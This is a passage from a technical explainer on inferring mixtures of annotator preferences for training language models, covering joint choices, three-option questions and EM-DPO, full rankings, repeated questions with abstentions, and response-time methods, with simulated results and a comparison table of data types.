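The wine store and the cheese store from the first section could collect such data by using a shared loyalty card to record which wines and cheeses people buy together. With three wines, three cheeses, and data from every combination of wine and cheese menus, they could recover the share of customers with each of the 36 possible pairs of rankings by subtracting across the wine menus and then across the cheese menus.

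Joint data also allow stricter tests. If neither choice influences the other, the share of people who choose a particular wine should not depend on which cheeses are on offer. Chambers and colleagues call this condition marginality, and prove that it isn't enough to show that the data could come from a population with fixed tastes. Suppose there are two wine menus and two cheese menus, each with a mild and a strong option, and customers split evenly on every menu. With three of the four combinations of menus, everyone buys two mild products or two strong ones. With the fourth, the second wine menu and the second cheese menu, everyone buys one mild product and one strong one. Marginality holds, and the wine data and the cheese data each look normal on their own. But no population with fixed tastes could make these joint choices, because anyone whose choices match in the first three combinations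 must also match in the fourth.

Chambers and colleagues also show that a joint version of the Block–Marschak conditions does not close this gap in general. Together with marginality, it does close the gap if either person's choices, considered separately, fit only one mixture.

All of this requires each customer to keep the same ranking between questions. If customers in the north drew a new ranking for every question, the four pairs of answers would be equally common.

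### One choice from three responses

Sometimes a developer can get only one answer from each person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers should then ask people to choose among three responses instead of two. In their model, each response i has a list of known features ψᵢ, such as how relevant or how informative it is. Each person has a list of tastes β, and their reward for a response is β·ψᵢ, the sum of its features weighted by those tastes. People choose according to logit, so the share of the population that picks response i is

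P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·ψⱼ)] f(β) dβ,

where f is the distribution of tastes. The aim is to recover f.

With two responses, this is impossible in general, because equal groups with opposite tastes, β and −β, split evenly on every pair, whatever β is. With three or more, a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 says that only one f fits the choice probabilities if:

- the features of each response vary over a region that includes zero
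- people's tastes are independent of the features of the responses they see
- the moments of f (the averages of the powers of β) are finite and do not grow too fast, a requirement known as Carleman's condition.

People need only pick the best of the three. They do not have to rank the other two.

Suppose that responses differ in how blunt they are and how readily they take a side. In one population, half of the people have tastes (1, 1), so they like both features, and half have tastes (−1, −1). In another, half have tastes (1, −1) and half have tastes (−1, 1). Both populations split evenly on every pair of responses, but they choose differently from three responses with features (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1). In the first population, each person strongly prefers one of the extremes, and only 12% choose the middle response. In the second, the two features cancel out for each person, so each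 response gets a third of the choices.

Two-option shares depend only on odd powers of people's tastes. If u is a person's difference in reward between two responses, the share that picks the better-scoring one is 1/2 + E[u]/4 − E[u³]/48 + …, where E is the average over the population. The spread of tastes depends on E[u²], which is absent from this share. With three responses whose rewards are u, 0 and −u, the middle one gets a share of 1/3 − E[u²]/9 + …, so the spread can be inferred from the data. Carleman's condition then ensures that the moments determine the whole distribution.

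The first formula also shows that choices between responses with slightly different features would reveal the average taste. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' finding that anonymous choices cannot reveal the average reward, because their model allows a person's rewards for different responses to be unrelated. Here, a person's tastes are the same for small and large differences in features.

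The theorem is consistent with Fishburn's example, in which neither choices from three fruits nor full rankings of any three distinguish the two canteens, because no set of three contains both the apple-banana pair and the cherry-date pair. In the theorem, a single response can combine two features, much as the lottery tickets in an earlier section combined two fruits. The theorem also assumes that the form of the noise is known. Without such features, customers would have to rank all four fruits or answer linked questions.

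Two-option questions can also distinguish these two populations when choices are noisy, provided the same person answers two of them. For example, each person could be asked whether they prefer a blunt response to a neutral one, and then whether they prefer one that takes a side to a neutral one. In the first population, 61% of people answer both questions the same way, compared with 39% in the second. The case for offering three responses therefore depends on each person answering only once.

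Chidambaram and colleagues consider people who answer many two-option questions. If we know a person's choice probabilities for enough pairs, we can solve linear equations for that person's β. This takes at least as many pairs as there are features, which they think is impractical for realistic reward models. But recovering everyone's complete tastes is more ambitious than finding which tastes tend to go together.

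The assumptions are hard to meet for chatbots. Developers rarely know which features people care about, and the independence assumption fails if people write their own prompts, because their choice of topic may be related to their tastes.

### Training a model for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose an algorithm, EM-DPO, that sorts annotators into types while training a separate language model for each type. It assumes that there are a fixed number of types, and starts with a copy of the original model for each one. It then repeats two steps:

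1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's estimated share of the population, multiplied by the probability that the type's model would make all of the annotator's choices.
2. Update each type's share, and retrain its model on everyone's choices, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to that type.

They tested it on descriptions of personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Each simulated user answered once, picking the phrase that suited them best. Each had one of three personalities, and the first two were exact opposites, the case that two-option data can't resolve. The table shows how often the best model for each personality agreed with that personality's choices.

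| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One ordinary DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Offering three phrases improved the results for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but they were still far below the results with known types, where the models also had plenty of data. For the third personality, a single ordinary model did slightly better. A theorem about unlimited data does not establish how many answers an algorithm will need, and this kind of algorithm can also converge to a poor solution, depending on where it starts.

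In a second test, 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 two-option questions based on opinion polls. EM-DPO's accuracy ranged from 71% to 77%, and an ordinary model's from 68% to 75%. Chidambaram and colleagues then combined the separate models into one, to limit the worst-off group's regret, which is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. The largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training.

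### Full rankings

A ranking of several options links one person's answers even if nobody records who gave it. If customers hand in anonymous rankings of the four fruits, the canteen can find the mixture from the share of customers who gave each ranking.

But developers often reduce rankings to pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI collected rankings of several responses per prompt and then converted each ranking into all its pairs. Many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst. Pooling the pairs loses the information that distinguishes the canteens.

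Tang and Feng instead train language models directly on people's single best choice or top few choices, which improved on pairwise methods for three open-weight models. But their method still gives each response to a prompt one reward, so it uses rankings to learn a shared standard more accurately and doesn't recover a mixture. A developer who wants the mixture has to keep the rankings whole and also fit a model that allows for different types of people.

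### Repeated questions and abstentions

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* uses three numbers for each question to separate the possible reasons for a split vote. A person's answer is +1 if they prefer the first response, −1 if they prefer the second and 0 if they have no preference. If their answer would vary between occasions, we take the average.

- The average preference μ is the average answer over the population.
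- Persistent disagreement τ is the variance of people's average answers. It is zero if everyone has the same average.
- The non-binary mass α is the share of answers that are 0. These include ties, refusals and cases where someone finds the responses impossible to compare.

When people must choose, the model assumes that those with no preference toss a fair coin. The share that picks the first response is then (1 + μ)/2, which reveals μ but not the other two numbers. They can take any non-negative values with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For a 50–50 split, where μ is zero, the extreme cases are three quite different worlds:

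| World | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People abstain if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the noise in the first world, personalise responses in the second, and ask for clarification in the third. Forced choices from anonymous people give no reason to prefer any one of these actions.

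Asking some people the same question twice reveals τ. Two answers coded as +1 or −1 disagree with probability (1 − E[Y₁Y₂])/2, where E[Y₁Y₂] is the average of their product. For two different people this average is μ², and for one person asked twice it is μ² + τ. Therefore

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2.

For example, if a question splits 60–40, two people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. If people contradict their own earlier answer 30% of the time when asked again, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.30) = 0.36. A developer can measure α directly by letting people abstain. Learning all three numbers requires both repeated questions and the option to abstain.

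The paper tests this only on synthetic data generated by the model. With 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with abstention allowed, a simple rule could reliably choose the right action only when it had both kinds of extra data. This confirms the mathematics but does not test the assumptions about people. The paper's general guarantee requires far more data. For the same three kinds of question, it would take about 36,000 ordinary answers, 9,100 repeats and 570 answers with abstention allowed to be 95% sure of the right action on a single question.

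Asking people the same question repeatedly could overstate persistent disagreement among them. Some people will remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, and someone with no preference might always pick the response on the left. Developers can reduce both problems by leaving time between repeats and changing the order of the responses.

Repeating a question does not show which opinions go together. In both of Fishburn's canteens, nobody ever changes their mind, so τ is 1 both for apples against bananas and for cherries against dates. A researcher can tell the canteens apart only by linking each person's answers to different questions, though repeated answers to the same question show whether this is worth trying.

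### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* relies on this pattern and works even if each person chooses only once.

It assumes that people decide according to the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. While someone compares two responses, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the response they prefer. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference between the two responses' utilities for that person. They choose the first response if the evidence reaches a threshold b, and the second if it reaches −b. If we ignore how long the decision takes, the probability of choosing the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

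Response times can distinguish the two populations in the previous section, which both choose a over b 52.2% of the time. In units where a person with no preference takes 1 on average, people in the first population, who all slightly prefer a, also take about 1. In the second, the 80% who mostly choose a take 0.97 and the 20% who strongly prefer b take 0.43, for an average of 0.86.

To estimate the average drift, the method gives each answer a weight w_b(t) that depends on its response time t. It adds the weight if the person chose the first response, subtracts it if they chose the second, and divides the total by the number of people. With a threshold of 1, an answer has a weight of 3 after 0.25 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units, and only 0.16 after 1 unit. These weights make a person with drift v contribute v on average, whatever v is, so the estimate is correct on average for any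 distribution of preferences.

The weights depend on the threshold, which the developer does not know. The method estimates it from the fastest answers, since their frequency depends mostly on how much evidence a person needs before answering. The paper proves that the combined estimate approaches the true average as the number of answers grows, provided that everyone has the same threshold and preference strength is bounded. It also extends the method to many responses, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

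The evidence comes from simulations and an experiment on intertemporal choice, in which people choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. In both, the method did about as well as one given the true threshold, while estimates from choices alone stopped improving before they reached the true values.

The shared threshold makes different people's preferences comparable. If one group waits for more evidence before choosing, its members will answer more slowly, and the method may underestimate the strength of their preferences. Response times can also include reading time. Someone may spend a minute reading two long chatbot responses and a second deciding between them. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems, but standard datasets for training language models do not record response times, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

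### Choosing what to collect

The best data to collect depend on what the developer wants to know:

| Data | What they reveal | Tell the canteens apart? | Extra cost | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked choices | Which preferences go together | Yes | More questions per person | Preferences are stable |
| Full rankings | The mixture itself | Yes | Much more effort with many options | People rank honestly and carefully |
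| One choice from three | The distribution of tastes | Only if options can combine both opinions | One more response to read | Known features and logit noise |
| Repeats | How much disagreement persists | No | Asking some questions twice | The two answers are independent |
| Abstentions | How many people have no preference | No | Almost none | People abstain only when they have no preference |
| Response times | The average strength of preference | No | Almost none | The timing model is right |

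Only linked choices and repeats require a record of which answers came from the same person. A random code, or a single form containing all the questions, can link the answers without a name. A long record could still identify someone, because twenty two-option questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and a person's combination may be unique. If the developer needs to know only how pairs of opinions are related, it can publish a table of joint answers for each pair of questions and keep the individual records private.

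Shirali and colleagues find that even limited information about annotators improves direct training methods such as DPO, and that full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the policy with the highest average reward.

Group labels do not fully replace linked answers, however. The opinion polls in Chidambaram and colleagues' second test show how each country answered each question, but not which answers came from the same person. The researchers therefore simulated users by drawing each answer from the country's overall shares. Two countries with the same shares would look identical in this data, even if one were like the north canteen and the other like the south. The MovieLens film ratings from the previous section keep each person's ratings together, so they can show which tastes go together within a group as well as between groups.
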